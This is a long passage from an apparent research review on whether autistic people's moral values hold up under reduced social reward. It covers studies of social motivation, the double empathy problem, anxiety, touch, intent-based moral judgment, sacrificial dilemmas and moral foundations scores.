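The theory has critics, although Byrnes wrote that everything he had found about it was "pretty positive". The psychologists Anna Remington and Uta Frith warned in 2014 that it rested heavily on the rat work. They also worried about its advice to shield young autistic children from stimulation, because too little stimulation early in life can do lasting damage. The theory also needs some further explanation for why many autistic people are under-sensitive to some sensations, such as pain or temperature, if their brains overreact to everything.

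#### Understanding people by reasoning

In his own version of the theory, Byrnes thinks the brainstem has innate detectors for signs that another person is close by, such as eye contact, speech and touch, and that each detector raises arousal. Too little arousal is boring and too much is overwhelming, so eye contact that most people find pleasantly stimulating could overwhelm an autistic person. The problem could instead start in other brain regions, which learn to predict the brainstem's reactions and may trigger them too readily.

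Byrnes suspects that the same happens with empathy. He thinks most people understand others by constantly running quick, effortless simulations of them. When a friend winces, for example, you briefly feel a trace of the wince. These simulations set off innate social reactions, and if the reactions are overwhelming, a child may learn to avoid the simulations. She can still learn to understand people, but she does it with general intelligence, the way a programmer works out how complicated software behaves. This would explain why some autistic people can reason well about what others think but have to learn deliberately what most people pick up without trying.

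Byrnes adds what he calls "wild speculation" that psychopathy is the opposite condition, in which the brain's empathy circuits barely respond. That would answer the philosophers' puzzle about why autistic people have a sense of morality and psychopaths do not. But he looked briefly for studies of sensory sensitivity in psychopaths and found little, so the idea is only a suggestion for now.

The effect on the argument about values depends on how well the avoidance works. If an autistic child still feels other people's distress, and feels it more strongly than most, then her Sympathy Reward is unusually strong. Ordinary values in her would show that values can survive too much of this reward, which isn't the claim at issue. But if she has learned to understand people without the simulations, her innate reactions may seldom fire, so her reward system would work but deliver very little reward.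 Her concern for others would then be evidence of robustness, unless a few overwhelming experiences in early childhood had already taught her most of it. No study has measured how often these reactions fire in anyone, autistic or not.

### The double empathy problem

Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, described the "double empathy problem" in *On the ontological status of autism* (2012). Milton argues that when an autistic and a non-autistic person fail to understand each other, each misjudges what the other wants and feels, although only the autistic person has a diagnosis that mentions this difficulty.

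Applied to reward, this means that an autistic person might be as able as anyone to enjoy company but seldom find company they enjoy. If most of the people you meet misread you, spending less time with them is a sensible response. Other people's reactions seem to contribute to this. Sasson and colleagues (2017) showed non-autistic people short recordings of autistic and non-autistic adults. The viewers were less keen to spend time with the autistic adults, but the difference disappeared when participants read only a transcript of what each person had said.

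The idea also predicts that autistic people should get on well with each other. Crompton and colleagues (2020) tested this with a version of the telephone game, in which each person passes a story on to the next. Chains of autistic people kept as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. But when Crompton's group repeated the test in 2025 with 311 people, the mixed chains did as well as the others. The larger study still counts against the view that autistic people are poor communicators in general. But it removes much of the support for a breakdown specific to communication between autistic and non-autistic people, at least on a task with clear rules. The results may differ for open-ended conversation, such as a chat at work.

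Milton's account fits quite well with Hao and colleagues' finding that autistic players were about as friendly as others towards characters they saw as similar to themselves. It doesn't fit the infant evidence, because the babies who looked at eyes less over time were watching recorded videos, and nobody on the screen could have misunderstood them. A mismatch with caregivers at home might have affected how they looked at videos, but that seems unlikely at four months old.

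If the double empathy problem explains most of the difference, then autistic people's social reward is intact but hard to get, and the survival of their values is little evidence of what happens when the reward is lost. People who rarely find good company will receive less reward over the years, and in Byrnes's theory values depend on the reward people actually receive. But most will still have a parent, a sibling or one good friend, and they can get Sympathy Reward even without a successful conversation.

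### Anxiety

Social anxiety is very common among autistic people. *A unique neural and behavioral profile of social anxiety in autism* (2025) gives estimates of 30% to 50%, around four times the rate in the general population, though these estimates come mainly from people without an intellectual disability. An anxious person may avoid a party she would have enjoyed, and on many measures she will look as if she doesn't care for parties.

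Bagg and colleagues tested whether anxiety could explain the link between social motivation and autism in 165 young people aged 10 to 16, of whom 70 were autistic. On each trial, participants chose between two boxes, one containing a picture of a smiling child and the other a picture of a household object. To open a box, they had to click through a set of padlocks, with a one-second wait after each. One box often had more padlocks than the other, and the researchers measured social motivation by how often participants chose the child's picture on those trials.

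Autistic participants chose faces 35% of the time, and non-autistic participants chose them 43% of the time. Both groups preferred the objects, which suggests that teenagers, autistic or not, don't find a stranger's smiling face very rewarding. The gap between the groups is about 0.44 standard deviations, so they overlap heavily.

Across the whole sample, young people with higher social motivation had fewer parent-reported autistic traits. Traits were 0.26 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of higher motivation, and 0.16 lower after Bagg and colleagues adjusted for anxiety. So anxiety could account for a good part of the link, but not all. Adjusting for theory of mind and emotion recognition made no difference. Social motivation was unrelated to either ability, which counts against the claim that weak motivation leads to weak social skill.

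Parents rated both anxiety and autistic traits, so a parent who tends to report problems would raise both scores and make anxiety look more important than it is. The study also took all its measurements at one time. If low social reward makes social situations stressful, anxiety is one of its effects, and adjusting for anxiety removes part of what the study was meant to measure.

The link between motivation and autistic traits appeared only in girls. Autistic girls chose faces 32% of the time and other girls 44%, while autistic and non-autistic boys hardly differed. The autistic girls were also about twice as anxious as the other girls. Bagg and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the evidence that the sexes differ was borderline (*p* = 0.06). Still, *Autistic Girls but Not Boys Show a Strong Association Between Internalizing Symptoms* (Waite, Fouladi and Iarocci, 2025) found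 a similar pattern in caregivers' reports on 386 children. Internalizing symptoms, such as anxiety and low mood, were closely tied to social motivation in autistic girls but not in autistic boys. So anxiety may explain low social motivation in some autistic people but not others.

A central symptom of social anxiety is fear that other people will judge you badly, and in earlier studies this fear was as closely related to social anxiety in autistic people as in everyone else. Someone who dreads disapproval cares what others think. Some of the fear may be about what follows from disapproval, such as bullying or losing a job, but it's hard to believe that it always is. So in the many autistic people with social anxiety, at least the part of Approval Reward that makes disapproval unpleasant seems to be working. If they care about being fair, that isn't evidence that fairness survives the loss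 of that reward.

### Touch

Touch is a useful case because people can dislike the sensation and still value the person. Li, Mello and colleagues found that autistic adults like social touch less on average but engage in it just as often (*Autistic adults prefer social touch less but engage just as much*, 2025). They gave autistic and non-autistic adults questionnaires and asked them to colour in a picture of a body to show how they felt about touch on different parts of the body and in different situations. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the touch in their lives.

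Autistic participants rated touch from a physiotherapist or at a dance class differently than non-autistic participants did, for example as less pleasant or less appropriate. The groups perceived touch similarly in intimate situations, such as with a romantic partner, and both said touch from a partner or child was the most comfortable and meaningful. Autistic participants' experience of touch depended more on how predictable it was, how sensitive their senses were, and how anxious or confident they felt.

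If social reward were generally weak, both a partner's touch and a dance teacher's should be less appealing. The results fit better with an intact reward that surprise or discomfort can easily spoil. However, the autistic group reported more difficulties with touch in romantic relationships and thought touch was less important for bonding. Some people may also put up with hugs they don't enjoy because a partner wants them, which would keep hugs frequent.

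*Reduced relationship-specific social touching and atypical association with emotional bonding* reports that autistic adults again preferred less touch from most people they knew, but that the amount they would allow was more closely related to the strength of the emotional bond than in other adults. This closer link seems to contradict part of the finding above, though both could be true. A woman who lets only her husband and sister hug her will show a very close match between touch and affection, even if she doesn't think hugging made her love them.

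Close relationships probably matter more than dance classes to the argument about values. If an autistic person still finds touch and company rewarding with the people they are closest to, the rewards most likely to have shaped their values may be the least changed.

### Which explanation fits best?

None of the other explanations accounts for the whole pattern. The result they explain least well is autistic people's weaker brain response while waiting for money. A coin on a screen is not overwhelming, waiting for it involves no social misunderstanding, and there is no autistic way of showing interest in it that researchers might overlook. Anxiety about the test could perhaps dampen the response, but otherwise the simplest explanation is still that rewards in general motivate autistic people modestly less.

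The other explanations fit autistic people's behaviour towards others better than low social reward does. Autistic children enjoyed a live text chat as much as other children did, and a text chat involves no eye contact, no tone of voice to misread and no risk of an unexpected hug. If social reward were much weaker in autism, removing these difficulties should not have been enough to close the gap. A small reduction in reward combined with a large increase in the difficulty of getting it would fit most of the evidence, and the proportions surely vary from person to person.

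That mixture makes autistic people as a group a poor test of whether values survive a large loss of social reward. A better test would use people who get little pleasure from company even when they are with someone they know well, in a quiet room, and not anxious. Researchers would have to measure both this pleasure and values in the same people, and include people with and without an intellectual disability.

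## How do autistic people judge harm and intention?

Most research on autistic people's morality is about judgment, the easiest level for values to pass. Typically, a researcher tells participants a short story in which one person harms another, then asks how wrong the act was. None of the studies below measured how rewarding participants found other people, so they offer evidence on whether autistic people's values are broadly human but don't directly test whether those values have survived a change in reward.

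### Moral rules and school rules

Psychologists distinguish moral rules, such as a school's rule against hitting, from conventional rules, such as its rule against talking while the teacher is talking. Talking would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but most people would think hitting was wrong even with her permission. Typically developing children treat the two kinds of rule differently from about the age of three.

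According to some theories, children learn to distinguish moral from conventional rules by imagining what it is like to be the victim. If so, autistic children who have trouble with theory of mind should struggle to do this. The psychologist James Blair tested this prediction in 1996 with two groups of autistic children, one that passed false-belief tests and one that failed them. Both groups made the distinction.

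Blair proposed that a child can be upset by crying without understanding minds. Other people's distress is unpleasant and makes the child stop what she is doing. In time she reacts the same way to acts that usually cause distress, even when nobody is crying. *Moral understanding in children with autism* (Grant et al., 2005) cites Blair's later finding that autistic children do have the bodily responses that go with empathy. The unpleasant reaction Blair described is close to the negative half of Sympathy Reward, so if Blair is right, autistic children may still have the social reward that matters most for morality.

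But a child who finds crying unpleasant might call hair-pulling "bad" for that reason alone, without thinking that anybody did anything wrong. Leslie, Mallon and DiCorcia (2006), in *Transgressors, victims, and cry babies*, called this the "knee jerk" hypothesis and wrote a story to test it. James and Tammy each have a cookie, and James wants both. The teacher says that anybody can eat their own cookie. Tammy eats hers, and James starts to cry. A child who condemns whatever makes someone cry would say that Tammy did something bad.

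Leslie and colleagues told this story to 17 autistic children, along with one about a girl who pulls another girl's hair and one about a boy who wears pyjamas to school. The autistic children averaged about twelve and a half years old but had the vocabulary of a typical five-year-old, and none had passed both of two standard false-belief tests. The comparison group was 15 typically developing four- and five-year-olds. Neither group condemned Tammy, though both condemned the girl who pulled hair.

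The groups also agreed about what the teacher could permit. Leslie and colleagues scored answers from −1 (not OK) to 1 (OK). When the teacher had allowed an act, both groups gave wearing pyjamas an average score of 0, but still gave pulling hair −0.41.

Permission should have changed children's view of pyjamas much more than their view of hair-pulling, but it improved the scores for both by similar amounts. Leslie and colleagues suggest this was because they used too few stories, and only seven of the autistic children were available to hear a second set. The typically developing children showed the same pattern, so this gives no reason to think that autistic children understand the rules differently.

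In another experiment, Leslie and colleagues used even simpler stories, in which one child hits another over a stuffed bear or shares her sweets with a child who has none. Nineteen autistic children judged hitting bad and sharing good, and thought that the teacher should punish the child who hit and reward the child who shared. Their judgments were much like those of typical four- and five-year-olds. Their scores on false-belief tests were almost unrelated to their judgments of the stories.

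The children went to special schools and had limited language, so these experiments reach a part of the spectrum that questionnaires usually miss.

Margoni and Surian (2016), in *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder*, object that children can get such answers right without considering anyone's intentions. If a girl in a story means to harm someone and succeeds, making her victim cry, a child who looks only at the result will reach the same verdict as one who considers what the girl was trying to do. They also cite an experiment by Weisberg and Leslie in which autistic children judged a wrong act more harshly if the victim cried, while crying made no such difference to typically developing children.

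As Margoni and Surian accept, the cookie story rules out the crudest version of this objection, because James cried and the children didn't blame Tammy. The children also weren't just repeating what the teacher said, since they still condemned hair-pulling after she had allowed it. But they may have been applying rules they had learned, such as "don't pull hair" and "you can eat your own food". In that case they knew right from wrong, but we can't tell from their answers whether they cared about the crying girl.

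Autistic people also tend to explain their judgments differently. In *Moral and social reasoning in autism spectrum disorders*, Shulman, Guberman and colleagues (2012) showed ten schoolyard misdeeds to 18 autistic and 18 non-autistic participants. Both groups thought that conventional rules depended more on the situation than moral rules did, though the autistic group drew this distinction less sharply. Autistic participants more often condemned an act in general terms, while non-autistic participants more often cited an abstract rule. The autistic group also thought of fewer situations in which the act would be acceptable. *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children* describes a similar pattern in earlier research, in which autistic children reached much the same verdicts as others but often justified them by repeating part of the story. Since autism affects communication,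 a limited explanation is poor evidence that the person's underlying values are shallow.

Disgust may be an exception to the similarity between autistic and non-autistic people's verdicts. Zalla and colleagues (2011) asked autistic adults about acts that were immoral, unconventional or disgusting. According to Margoni and Surian's review, autistic people do not rate moral violations as more serious than harmless but disgusting acts, such as drinking tomato soup out of the bowl at a dinner party. This could be because they rank values differently or react more strongly to unpleasant sights and sounds.

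The method also has a weakness unrelated to autism. Nearly all the evidence for the distinction comes from misdeeds that young children might commit at school. When researchers asked people online about a much wider range of harms, they did not find the usual pattern of answers. So these studies show that autistic children share other children's view of hitting and hair-pulling, but their views on lying, neglect or war could still differ.

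### Accidents and failed attempts

To find out whether people judge by intentions or by results, researchers write stories in which the two come apart. The Transmitter's *'Mind blindness' affects moral reasoning in autism* describes one of these. Two friends, Grace and Mary, are having coffee at a chemical plant. Mary asks for sugar, and Grace passes her a dispenser labelled "Sugar". It contains poison, and Mary dies. By varying what Grace believes and what is in the dispenser, a researcher can produce four cases:

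| | It is sugar, and Mary is fine | It is poison, and Mary dies |
|---|---|---|
| **Grace thinks it is sugar** | Neutral act | Accidental harm |
| **Grace thinks it is poison** | Attempted harm | Intentional harm |

In *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism* (2011), Moran, Young and colleagues gave 13 autistic and 15 non-autistic adults 24 stories like this, six of each kind. The autistic participants' average IQ was 120, and in a separate experiment they did as well as non-autistic adults on false-belief questions. Everyone rated each act from 1 (completely forbidden) to 7 (completely permissible).

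The two groups rated neutral acts, attempted harm and intentional harm similarly, but the autistic group judged accidents more harshly. The gap was large, at about 1.1 standard deviations, although with so few people the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.9. Non-autistic participants clearly thought it was worse to try to kill someone and fail than to kill someone by accident. The autistic participants' ratings of the two did not reliably differ.

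Moran and colleagues conclude that the autistic adults relied too little on the person's innocent intention, and therefore too much on the bad outcome. The autistic adults were less willing to accept a good intention as an excuse, but they still held a bad one against people. When Grace tried to poison Mary and failed, they condemned her about as much as everyone else did, even though Mary enjoyed her coffee.

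People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in emotional responses, tended to judge failed attempts to kill as permissible when given the same stories. Moran and colleagues think these patients understood the intent to kill but had no emotional reaction to it. If autistic people didn't care what others intend to do to each other, we might expect them to answer the same way, but they don't.

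More recent research suggests that the victim's suffering strongly influences how autistic people judge accidents. Graphic descriptions of an injury usually make people want to punish intentional harm more severely, but not accidental harm, because people take the innocent intention into account. Fittipaldi, Armony and colleagues (2023), in *Emotional descriptions increase accidental harm punishment and its cortico-limbic signatures*, found that autistic people did punish accidents more when the description was emotional. A reader who cares about Mary and is horrified by her death would give the harsh ratings that Moran and colleagues found if Grace's innocence did little to offset the horror.

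### Why the results conflict

Not every study has found this harshness about accidents. In *Integrating intention and context*, Baez, Rattazzi and colleagues (2012) gave the same four kinds of story to about 30 adults, some with an Asperger diagnosis, and found no difference between the groups on any of them.

The research on children is also inconsistent. According to Margoni and Surian's review, Grant and colleagues found that autistic children blamed someone more for causing harm on purpose than by accident, though their explanations didn't mention intentions. But when Steele and colleagues asked autistic children aged 4 to 14 about people who missed a meeting, the children didn't distinguish between someone who had cancelled without telling anyone and someone whose bus had broken down.

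In *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment*, Fadda, Parisi and colleagues (2016) gave 30 autistic and 30 typically developing children a classic task from the psychologist Jean Piaget. Each child heard about one character who meant well but caused harm and another who meant harm but caused none, then said which was naughtier. Margoni and Surian mention this study alongside others in which autistic children tended to judge by outcomes.

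*Morality in autism spectrum disorder* (Dempsey, Moore and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the field and found only 29 studies of moral decision-making in autistic children and adults, with diverse findings. Small samples could explain much of the disagreement. A study with 15 people in each group will detect a true difference of half a standard deviation only about one time in four. Detecting it four times in five takes about 64 people per group. So if autistic people judge accidents moderately more harshly, most studies with 15 people per group would miss it, and those that found it would tend to exaggerate it.

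The difficulty of the task may matter as well. In *The acquisition of intent-based moral judgment in children* (2017), Margoni and Surian wrote that judging by intentions develops late in autistic people and may never develop fully. But two years later, they and a colleague reported an experiment with a new task, designed to make it easier for autistic children to keep track of a character's intentions while deciding what to say. Most of the time, the children blamed the character who had tried and failed to harm someone, and excused the one who had caused harm by accident.

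This is the most informative of the experiments with children, because a child who judged by outcomes would have given the opposite answer in both cases. It also helps to fill a gap that Margoni and Surian noted in a *Corrigendum* to their 2016 article, which is that earlier studies had mainly tested autistic people on accidental harm. Failed attempts are at least as important, because nobody can condemn them without considering what the person meant to do.

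### Different values or different information?

Two people who disagree about Grace may have different values. One may think that killing someone is very bad even if the killer couldn't have known the act was dangerous, while the other thinks that only intentions matter. Or they may share values but differ in how easily they keep Grace's belief in mind while thinking about Mary's death. Only a difference in values would count against the claim that autistic people's values are broadly human.

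The simplified task favours the second explanation. If autistic children thought accidents deserve as much blame as attempted harm, making the task easier shouldn't have led them to excuse accidents. Typical development fits this explanation too. Moran and colleagues cite research in which four-year-olds said that someone who tried to help a lost traveller but sent him the wrong way was naughtier than someone who tried to mislead him and failed. Between the ages of 5 and 11, children become more willing to excuse accidents. Presumably the younger children have the same values as the older ones, and nobody suggests that they find other people unrewarding.

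Brain studies suggest the same thing. In non-autistic people, activity in the right temporoparietal junction, a region important for theory of mind, is associated with greater forgiveness of accidents. When researchers briefly disrupted this region with magnetic pulses, people relied less on what the character in the story had believed. The pulses are unlikely to have temporarily changed their values. Margoni and Surian add that in one brain-imaging study, activity in this region differed between intentional and accidental harm in non-autistic adults, but not in autistic adults.

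Harshness about accidents isn't specific to autism either. *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* used the same kind of stories and found it in young people who grew up in institutions. Part of the difference was related to executive functions, the skills people use to hold information in mind and control their responses, but a gap remained after the researchers adjusted for these. The young people may have had less practice at working out what others mean. If weak social reward also reduces this practice, as the social motivation hypothesis claims, it could make autistic people harsher about accidents without changing what they care about.

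The case against a difference in values is weaker for Moran and colleagues' participants. They were highly intelligent, could answer questions about false beliefs, and could see the whole story on the screen while they gave their ratings, so it is very unlikely that they had forgotten what Grace thought. Some may have decided that she was careless. Moran and colleagues ask whether it is reasonable to assume that white powder in an unfamiliar chemical factory is sugar. Someone who thinks Grace should have checked has a slightly stricter view of negligence, which is an ordinary moral disagreement.

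Moran and colleagues describe the autistic group's answers as an impairment, although they accept that their stories have no correct answers and that non-autistic people also disagree about accidents. Dempsey and colleagues suggest that future research could use a framework that doesn't assume autistic people have a deficit. This would make it easier to consider that some autistic people have thought about accidents and reached a stricter conclusion.

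#### Explaining why a crime is wrong

The question has consequences in court. Michael and Brewer (2025), in *Detecting Criminal Intent in Social Interactions*, note that defence lawyers sometimes argue that autistic people are vulnerable to involvement in crime because they have trouble inferring others' intentions. A related study from Flinders University in Australia, *The Understanding of Wrongfulness by Autistic Individuals in the Criminal Justice System* (2025), included 55 autistic and 57 non-autistic adults, a much larger sample than in most of the studies above.

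Participants read about crimes and explained why each act was or wasn't wrong. Some versions of the stories described the offender's intent and the resulting harm, and others left them out. The researchers scored participants on how much they discussed intent and harm in their explanations. Autistic participants scored lower overall, but the gap was smaller when the story described the harm. When the story left out both intent and harm, the researchers still found some evidence of a gap, which theory of mind did not explain.

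This suggests that many autistic people take harm into account once they know about it but are less likely to work it out for themselves, which would be a difference in information. However, participants can raise their scores by repeating what the story says, so the extra information might narrow the gap without changing how they thought.

The scores also don't measure whether people recognised that the acts were wrong. Someone who writes "because it's stealing" gives the right verdict and a good reason without mentioning intent or harm. The researchers conclude that autistic people may not consider intent or potential harm when they do something illegal or face a wrongful situation. That conclusion goes well beyond what people wrote about a story. An autistic person might leave out the harm because it seems too obvious to mention, and still think of it immediately if a friend suggested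 robbing a neighbour.

### Sacrificing one person to save several

In a sacrificial dilemma, the only way to save several people is to harm one. Researchers call choosing the harm a utilitarian answer, because utilitarians think we should do whatever is best for everyone overall. Most people would divert a runaway trolley from five people even if it would then kill one, but most would not push someone to their death to save the five. Psychologists call the pushing case personal, because it requires direct physical force against the victim, and the diverting case impersonal.

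A popular explanation for this difference is that the thought of pushing someone triggers a strong emotional reaction that includes concern for the victim. If so, people who feel less concern should be more willing to push. That makes personal dilemmas a better test of motivation than the story about pyjamas, although the choices are still hypothetical.

Gleichgerrcht and colleagues (2013) found that autistic adults were more willing than others to sacrifice someone in a personal dilemma, and reported finding the situation less distressing. They suggested that the autistic participants were less likely to see things from the victim's point of view. But the study used only one personal dilemma, so the result may depend on its details.

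Patil and colleagues (2016) asked 15 autistic and 16 non-autistic adults whether they would carry out the action described in each of six personal dilemmas, six impersonal dilemmas and six practical problems with no moral content. In the personal dilemmas, the autistic group agreed to harm someone about 12 percentage points less often than the non-autistic group, the reverse of the earlier finding. The difference was not statistically significant, and the true figure could be anywhere from 27 points less often to 4 points more often. Both groups were much more willing to act in impersonal dilemmas than in personal ones.

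The autistic participants also found every scenario more emotionally arousing than the other participants did, including the practical problems. This doesn't fit the idea that autistic people reason without emotion, but it isn't evidence of extra concern for victims, since the practical problems had none.

#### Opposite effects of autistic traits and alexithymia

Patil and colleagues thought that two opposing tendencies might cancel out in the average. Seven of their 15 autistic participants scored above the clinical cut-off for alexithymia, and none of the non-autistic participants did. They therefore analysed autistic traits and alexithymia separately within the autistic group, using questionnaires that measured empathic concern, which is concern for the person who is suffering, and personal distress, which is one's own discomfort in a tense or upsetting situation.

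Participants with more autistic traits reported more personal distress, and those with more distress were less willing to harm someone. Participants with more alexithymia tended to report less empathic concern, and those with less concern were more willing to do so. After adjusting for the other trait, age, gender and depression, an increase of one standard deviation in autistic traits was associated with a decrease of 0.70 standard deviations in utilitarian answers, while the same increase in alexithymia was associated with an increase of 0.84.

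This could explain why the two studies disagree. A sample of autistic people with a lot of alexithymia would look unusually utilitarian, while a sample with little would look unusually reluctant to do harm. Gleichgerrcht and colleagues may have recruited more people with alexithymia.

However, an analysis with this many variables needs far more than 15 people. When two traits often occur together, a small sample can easily produce large effects in opposite directions by chance. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may be unstable for this reason. They also describe an earlier study that found limited support for their account. In that study, alexithymia predicted moral judgments in non-autistic people but not in autistic people.

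Some autistic people may rely more on explicit rules than on feelings. In Patil and colleagues' autistic group, people who did better on a non-verbal reasoning test tended to be less willing to harm someone, while in the other group they tended to be more willing. Patil and colleagues suggest that these autistic participants used their reasoning ability to learn firm rules against causing harm. Someone who had learned such rules would give ordinary answers even if they felt nothing for the victim, so dilemmas may not separate knowing what is right from caring about it as well as researchers hoped.

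If the alexithymia result holds up, it counts against the claim that values are robust. Empathic concern is probably the closest thing to Sympathy Reward that these studies measured, and people with less of it gave different answers about when killing is acceptable. But someone who would push one person to save five might care a great deal about the five, and a yes-or-no answer can't distinguish them from someone who cares little about any of the six.

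## Which moral values do autistic people hold?

Trolley problems describe situations that people will almost certainly never face. Researchers can also ask people directly what they consider when deciding whether something is wrong. The answers give some idea of which values people rank highest, and these rankings are a harder test of robustness than whether people condemn hitting.

Most research on autistic people's moral values uses moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed. According to the theory, people in every culture build their morality on at least five foundations. Care and fairness are "individualizing" values, which protect individuals. Loyalty, authority and purity are "binding" values, which hold groups together. The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) measures each foundation with six questions.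 People rate from 0 to 5 how relevant something is to right and wrong, or how much they agree with a statement.

| Value | Sample question | Average score of politically moderate Americans (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Care | How relevant is it whether someone was cruel? | 20.2 |
| Fairness | How relevant is it whether someone acted unfairly? | 20.5 |
| Loyalty | Do you agree that you are proud of your country's history? | 16.0 |
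| Authority | Do you agree that all children need to learn respect for authority? | 16.5 |
| Purity | Do you agree that chastity is an important virtue? | 12.6 |

The main doubt about the questionnaire is whether it measures five distinct values, because people's answers fit five clusters poorly. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, analysed answers from about 2,000 people in Britain and found that answers about care and fairness each formed one cluster, while answers about the three binding values formed five. Loyalty to one's country, for example, was separate from loyalty to one's family or group. The same structure fitted four other samples, including people in the US, Australia and China. Someone with a low loyalty score may therefore dislike patriotism but still be devoted to their family, and none of the questions mentions friends.

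Comparing two groups also requires the questions to mean the same thing to both. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* reports mixed evidence on whether they do, even for men and women. One authority question is about whether an action caused chaos or disorder, and an autistic person who finds noise and unpredictability unbearable might rate that highly without having much respect for authority.

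### Two studies of autistic adults

*Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds* (Greenberg, Holt and colleagues, 2024) compared 307 adults who said they had a clinical diagnosis of autism with 415 who had no diagnosis and didn't suspect that a close relative was autistic. Everyone completed the questionnaire online. The comparison group had a higher proportion of women, so the researchers compared women with women and men with men.

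Autistic people of both sexes gave about as much weight to care as other people did. Autistic women scored higher than other women on fairness and lower on loyalty and authority. Based on the reported statistics, each of these gaps was about a third of a standard deviation. Purity scores did not differ significantly between autistic women and other women, and autistic men did not differ significantly from other men on any of the five values.

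The abstract's claim that autistic people scored lower on all three binding values goes beyond these results. But the results also don't show that autistic men value loyalty and authority as much as other men do. With 142 autistic men and 116 others, the study had about a one-in-three chance of missing a true gap of 0.3 standard deviations.

Greenberg and colleagues also compared each group's scores on the two individualizing values, care and fairness. Autistic women, autistic men and non-autistic men all scored higher on fairness, while non-autistic women scored higher on care. Autistic women therefore ranked the two values in the order typical of men.

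In *Reduced Reporting of Social Comparison Emotions and Valuation of Group-Based Morals*, Loustau, Dungan and Young (2024) gave the questionnaire to two further samples. The first was 18 autistic and 44 non-autistic adults from the Boston area who had originally signed up for brain-imaging research. All 18 autistic participants had an Asperger diagnosis from a clinician. Based on the results, the researchers predicted that autistic people would score lower on binding values but no lower on individualizing ones. They preregistered their hypotheses and tested them online with a second sample of 205 autistic and 238 non-autistic adults.

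Both predictions were correct. The table shows how far the autistic group's average was above or below the other group's, and an asterisk marks each statistically significant difference.

| Value | In person (*d*) | Online (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Fairness | 0.07 | 0.12* |
| Loyalty | −0.32 | −0.13* |
| Authority | −0.49* | −0.20* |
| Purity | −0.39* | −0.14* |

For the binding values together, *d* was −0.39 in person and −0.16 online. Loustau and colleagues included the variation between questions as well as between people, which makes these figures smaller than they would be on the usual measure. Their test statistics imply gaps of roughly 0.7 and 0.3 on that measure. The online figure is much more reliable because it comes from over ten times as many autistic people. It is also close to the gaps Greenberg and colleagues found in women.

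#### Politics and self-identification

American liberals usually score much lower than conservatives on binding values, and the autistic participants online were more liberal than the others. Loustau and colleagues therefore adjusted for political views, age and gender. The gap in binding scores between autistic and non-autistic participants remained, but it was small. A one-point difference on their seven-point political scale, from very liberal to very conservative, was associated with a larger difference in binding scores than being autistic was.

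The adjustment for politics could be too small or too large. A single question measures politics crudely, so some of the remaining gap may still be political. But if people become liberal partly because they have little respect for authority, the adjustment also removes some of the difference in values. Zakharin and Bates cite research suggesting that politics shapes people's answers to the questionnaire rather than the reverse, which would make the second problem less serious.

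Greenberg and colleagues did not ask their autistic participants about politics, so political differences could explain some of the gap they found in women. They still write of autistic people's "attraction to libertarian politics". That idea comes from a separate sample of the general population, in which people more drawn to analysing rule-based systems than to empathizing were more often libertarians.

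Another weakness of the online study is that its autistic group included people who were still seeking a diagnosis or simply identified as autistic. Someone who has never seen the point of deferring to a boss might read about autism and recognise themselves partly for that reason. Their low authority score would then help explain why they were in the autistic group, whereas the study treats it as a result of being autistic. The Boston participants all had a diagnosis and showed the same pattern, which eases this concern. But 16 of those 18 were men, and Greenberg and colleagues found no clear difference in a much larger group of men.

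### Envy and schadenfreude

Loustau and colleagues also measured envy and schadenfreude, which is pleasure at someone else's misfortune. Participants imagined being a person struggling to achieve certain goals. Men read about Sam, who had similar goals and was far more successful, and Donna, who had different goals and was about as successful as they were. Women read about Samantha and Don. Participants rated how much envy they would feel if they learned, for example, that Sam had a high salary, and how much pleasure they would feel if his bonus was very small. The researchers subtracted the ratings for Donna from the ratings for Sam.

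In person, autistic participants reported much less schadenfreude than non-autistic participants (*d* = −0.74), but this result did not replicate online, where the difference was small and not significant (*d* = −0.04). The difference in envy was similar in person (*d* = −0.32) and online (*d* = −0.29), with autistic participants reporting less, but it was significant only online. The in-person sample included 18 autistic people, too few to confirm a difference of that size.

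Envy seems to be somewhat lower in autistic people on this measure. But because of the subtraction, the score reflects only the extra envy people feel towards a successful rival who resembles them, so someone who envied Sam and Donna equally would score zero. Alexithymia could also lower the scores, because a person who has trouble recognising envy in themselves may report little of it towards anyone.

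The lower envy and the lower binding scores probably have separate causes. If both came from caring little about groups and rank, people with low binding scores should also report less envy, but binding scores and envy were barely correlated in the online sample (*r* = 0.06).

### Children and interviews

Autistic children do not show the pattern found in adults. *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children* describes an experiment with 25 autistic and 23 non-autistic Canadian children, nearly all aged 8 to 12. The children heard four short stories about each foundation, such as one about a child who calls his parents bad words (authority) and one about a child who tells outsiders his club's secret password (loyalty). If they thought an act was bad, they showed how bad by choosing one of five circles of increasing size and redness.

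The researchers had expected autistic children to judge violations of authority and purity more harshly than other children, but they found no significant difference on any of the five values. Autistic children averaged 15.9 out of 20 for authority, compared with 15.4 for the others, and also scored slightly higher for loyalty and purity, so there was no hint of weaker binding values. However, the study could only reliably detect medium or large differences, and many children gave authority violations the worst possible rating, which left little room for a difference to appear.

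The groups did differ on four extra stories about harmless breaches of social norms, such as eating soup with a fork. Autistic children rated these about twice as bad as the other children did. When they considered a breach bad, autistic children wanted the culprit punished 77% of the time, compared with 32% for the other children. The researchers suggest that autistic children may have been corrected or punished for such things themselves and concluded that this is what happens to people who do them.

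Perhaps these children will come to care less about convention as they grow up and have more chances to question the rules or be left out by the people who enforce them. But the questions also differ, so a child who disapproves of swearing at parents could become an adult who is not proud of his country's history without any change in his values. Only a study that follows the same people from childhood could separate these explanations.

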